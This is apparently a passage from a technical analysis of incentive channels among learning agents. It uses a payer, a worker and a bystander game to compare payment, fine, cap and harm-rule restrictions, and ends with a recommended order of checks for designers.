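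## One game played under each restriction

The restrictions are easier to compare in a single game with a possible victim outside the deal. A payer, P, wants a job done. The only player who acts is a worker, W, who can idle, help P, or sabotage a bystander, B. Sabotaging B benefits P even more than helping P does.

| W's action | P | W | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
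| Helps P | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Sabotages B | 12 | −1 | −20 | −9 |

Without a channel, W idles, because either of its other actions would lower its payoff by 1. The baseline is therefore 0 for everyone, and the largest cooperation gain is 8. Unless stated otherwise, payments are binding and budget-balanced, and everyone knows the figures in the table. Results are written in the order (P, W, B), and a payment of "just over 1" is rounded to 1.

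### Positive payments alone

Suppose only P can pay, and it cannot impose fines. A payment of just over 1 is enough to get W to do either job. P keeps 8 if it buys help and 11 if it buys sabotage, so it buys sabotage, and the payoffs are (11, 0, −20). P funds the whole payment and W prefers to accept it, yet the total payoff is 9 below the baseline.

Kolumbus and colleagues derive a general condition for when one payer gains by moving learning agents from outcome $x$ to outcome $y$. Applied here, P's gain is

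$$\big[w(y)-w(x)\big]-\sum_{j\neq P}R_j(x,y),$$

where $w$ is the total return. $R_j(x,y)$ is the most that agent $j$ could get if the others acted as in $y$, minus what it gets in $x$. For W this is 0 whichever job P buys, since W could always idle. For B it is 0 under help and −20 under sabotage. P's gain is therefore 8 − 0 = 8 from help and −9 + 20 = 11 from sabotage. Sabotage pays although it lowers the total, because most of the loss falls on an agent that P doesn't have to compensate.

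### When the bystander can pay

If B can make payments too, it can offer P just over 3 on condition that W helps. P then gets slightly more if W helps than the 11 it would get from sabotage. The result is (11, 0, −3), and the total of 8 is the highest possible. But B has paid to prevent sabotage that W would never have carried out without the channel. If B refused to pay, it would end at −20, so P is extorting B even if P never makes a demand.

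The price depends on who sets the terms. If P makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can charge just under 20, and the result is (28, 0, −20). The threat is credible without any commitment because P would prefer to buy sabotage if B refused.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses a seller in a similar position. Each potential buyer suffers if someone else gets the object, and cannot avoid that harm by staying out of the market. A seller that can commit to its selling procedure can collect money even from buyers that receive nothing. If the harms are much larger than the object's value to the buyers, the seller does best to take their money and keep the object. The motivating case is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union and received American aid and Russian debt relief after agreeing to give up its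 nuclear weapons.

B could also pay W directly, competing with P to influence W. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies this kind of contest, in which each bidder offers a decision-maker a menu of payments for the actions the decision-maker could take. Both pairs of menus below satisfy the paper's conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

| | If W idles | If W helps | If W sabotages |
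|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: P offers | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| First pair: B offers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| W's return | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second pair: P offers | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Second pair: B offers | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| W's return | 11 | −1 | 11 |

With the first pair, W is indifferent and in equilibrium it helps. The result is (8, 3, −3), so B again loses 3, but W collects the money. With the second pair, W idles and B pays 11, so the result is (0, 11, −11). Neither bidder can do better alone, because either would have to offer at least 12 for help, which is more than help is worth to P and more than B already pays.

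Bernheim and Whinston prove that the total is always maximised when bids reflect the bidders' relative preferences. The second pair does not meet this condition, because P offers 12 more for sabotage than for help, although sabotage is worth only 3 more to it.

Escrow leaves open who should pay and how much. Under the worst-case learning rule of Liu and colleagues, P would pay 9 to W for helping and B would pay 20 to W for W's restraint. The result would be (0, 28, −20), even though a payment of 1 from P would have been enough.

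Excluding B from the channel would end these payments but leave B exposed to sabotage. Jackson and Wilkie point out that in a well-known model of contracts that keep out a competitor, the competitor can't make an offer either.

### Adding fines and a harm rule

Fines strengthen P's position further. If P can fine W 1.1 for anything except sabotage, W loses 1 by sabotaging B and 1.1 by idling, so it sabotages B. The result is (12, −1, −20).

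The next version adds the rule against incentives that push a third party below its baseline, and applies it to fines as well as payments. P can still fine W 1.1 for either idling or sabotaging B. W gets −1 by helping, −1.1 by idling and −2.1 by sabotaging B, so it helps. The payoffs are (9, −1, 0). The rule protects B, but P still coerces W.

The designer has to apply the harm rule to what W does under the fine, whatever the stated condition. A fine for idling alone could result in harm to B, even though its condition doesn't mention B. W would get −1 whether it helped or sabotaged B, and P would gain if W happened to choose sabotage.

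If the designer bans fines and keeps the harm rule, P pays W just over 1 for help and the result is (8, 0, 0). Nobody is below the baseline, and the group keeps the whole cooperation gain. B has no reason to pay for protection because P can no longer buy sabotage. However, P takes almost all of the gain, and neither rule prevents this.

### Caps, consent and blocking

If there is no harm rule, a cap on payments can't block sabotage without also blocking help, because both cost W the same. Under a cap of 0.5, P can't cover W's cost of 1 for either job, so W idles. Under a cap of 2, P can buy either one and chooses sabotage. The useful range for help is 1 to 9, and every cap in that range also allows sabotage.

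With a cap of 2, B can no longer pay P the 3 needed to change P's decision. But if B can pay W, the cap helps B by limiting W's gain from sabotage to 1. B then has to pay W only just over 1, and the result is (8, 1, −1).

Limiting payments to half of W's own reward rules out all of them, since W earns −1 by working and 0 by idling.

A cap of 0.5 works much better if it limits each round of promises instead of the total, as in the staged protocol that Geffner and colleagues propose. In three rounds, P can build up an offer of just over 1 for help. If P starts promising payments for sabotage instead, B can end the process after the first round, when the 0.5 on offer is still too little to tempt W.

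A right to refuse fines protects W but not B. W refuses every fine, so P has to pay W for what it wants, and without a harm rule, P pays W to sabotage B.

A vote that lets any agent void all the payments protects B. Geffner and colleagues show that such a vote can support any split of the highest total that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. But they consider it unrealistic, because it lets agents nullify other agents' binding contracts. The vote would also let B hold out for a share of the 8, although B contributes nothing.

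Finally, suppose the designer allows only positive payments and enforces the harm rule, but P can block W's way, in which case P loses 0.5 and W loses 2. If P is committed to blocking W whenever W disobeys, W loses 2 by disobeying and 1 by obeying. Blocking is an ordinary action, so a harm rule that covers only the channel doesn't apply to it. P can therefore demand sabotage, and the result is (12, −1, −20). If the designer also prevents P from using blocking to obtain sabotage, P can still demand unpaid help, and the result is (9, −1, 0).

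Without commitment, the threat is weak, because once W has disobeyed, P gains nothing by blocking it and loses another 0.5. Jackson and Wilkie observe that the players may all gain by renegotiating a punishment that also hurts the punisher, but would not all gain by cancelling a payment. Here, calling off the block would leave P better off by 0.5 and W by 2. But P could charge W up to 2 for calling it off, so renegotiation doesn't protect W.

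### The results compared

The share in the last column is the total divided by 8. It is negative when the group ends up worse off than without a channel.

| Rules | Result (P, W, B) | Total reward | Largest loss below baseline | Share of cooperation gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Positive payments from P only | (11, 0, −20) | −9 | 20 (B) | −113% |
| B can also pay P, and B makes the offer | (11, 0, −3) | 8 | 3 (B) | 100% |
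| B can also pay P, and P names the price | (28, 0, −20) | 8 | 20 (B) | 100% |
| Payments and fines from P, no harm rule | (12, −1, −20) | −9 | 20 (B) | −113% |
| Payments and fines from P, harm rule | (9, −1, 0) | 8 | 1 (W) | 100% |
| Positive payments only, harm rule | (8, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Positive payments from P, cap of 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Positive payments from P, cap of 2 | (11, 0, −20) | −9 | 20 (B) | −113% |
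| Positive payments from P, cap at half of W's reward | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Payments and fines from P, W can refuse fines | (11, 0, −20) | −9 | 20 (B) | −113% |
| Positive payments only, harm rule on the channel, committed blocking | (12, −1, −20) | −9 | 20 (B) | −113% |
| The same, with the harm rule extended to blocking | (9, −1, 0) | 8 | 1 (W) | 100% |

Five of the thirteen rows have the highest possible total, but only one of those five leaves nobody below the baseline. Two rows under caps also leave nobody worse off, but only because cooperation ends.

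### The order of checks

With trained agents, a designer doesn't know in advance what each rule will do and has to measure it. The order of the checks matters because some restrictions can hide the problems that other checks would find.

1. Train the agents several times with no channel and with blocking disabled, and record each agent's return. Use the same amount of random exploration as in later runs. If W chooses at random among its three actions 10% of the time, it will sabotage B in about 3% of rounds, which costs B 0.67 on average even without a channel.
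2. Train with the channel and compare each agent's return with its baseline. In the game, a total of 8 could conceal a loss of 20 for B.
3. Test for harm to third parties. Query P's incentive function for each of W's actions, then train a new worker on P's payments alone and see what happens to B. This check comes before any limit on fines, because P can buy sabotage without them.
4. Set B's payments to zero and let all the agents learn again. If B's return falls from −3 to −20, B was paying for protection. If it rises to 0, B was overspending.
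5. Calculate the most W can get by refusing to help. This is 0 when P can only pay for help, and −1.1 when P fines W for everything else.
6. Run the four-condition test for coercion through ordinary actions, with blocking as the harmful action.
7. Choose a cap last. With a cap of 0.5 in place from the start, W would have idled and B would have been safe, so the designer might never have learned that P would pay for sabotage.

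After changing a rule, the designer should repeat the checks from the second onwards, because banning fines, for example, could lead P to start blocking W.

### Assumptions that change the results

The game assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. If B didn't know how much P gains from sabotage, it might offer only 2.5 for protection. P would then refuse, and B would lose 20. Offering 4 would cost B only 1 more than necessary, so a cautious B would overpay.

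The designer can also misjudge the payoffs. If sabotage lowered B's payoff by only 2, it would produce a total of 9, and a strict harm rule would reduce that total by 1 by forcing P to buy help instead. If sabotage were allowed, P could compensate B in full and still end with 9, compared with 8 from buying help. As in Escape Room, a cap of 2 would end cooperation if every reward grew tenfold.

W can learn to respond to a payment without knowing the payoffs. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent that can move quickly and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. Once the agent receives a simple subsidy, it learns to take the detour more often. Because the pollution existed before the payments, a victim that paid to reduce it would be accepting an offer when measured against the no-channel baseline,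 whereas B pays to avoid a harm that the channel created.

Honest deals need commitment too, since W would idle if it expected P to keep the money. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a party acting alone usually finds it much harder to commit to a conditional response than to a fixed action. A trained incentive function, however, commits its agent to a conditional response for as long as the function's parameters stay fixed.

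The order of commitments can also affect who is protected. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an informed party, such as a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective, and a customer deciding whether to buy it. If the shopkeeper commits to payments first, the original level of welfare is guaranteed, but the highest total may be unattainable. If the customer commits first, the highest total is always possible, but the original level of welfare may not be guaranteed. In the game with P and B, the total is 8 whoever makes the offer, but B loses 3 if B makes it and 20 if P does.

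Most rows of the table also assume a single payer, as in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), where one leader alone commits to payments that depend on the outcome. A cap on each payment gives less protection when there are several payers. A cap of 0.6 would stop one agent from buying sabotage, but two agents that both profited from it could together pay W 1.2.

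If all three agents can make unlimited promises, W may keep idling even though helping would benefit the group. W can post the kind of bond that Jackson and Wilkie describe by promising to pay P and B 42 each if it does anything but idle. P would then have to pay W just over 85 to get it to work, and would get back only 42. The net cost of 43 is far more than the 12 P could gain.
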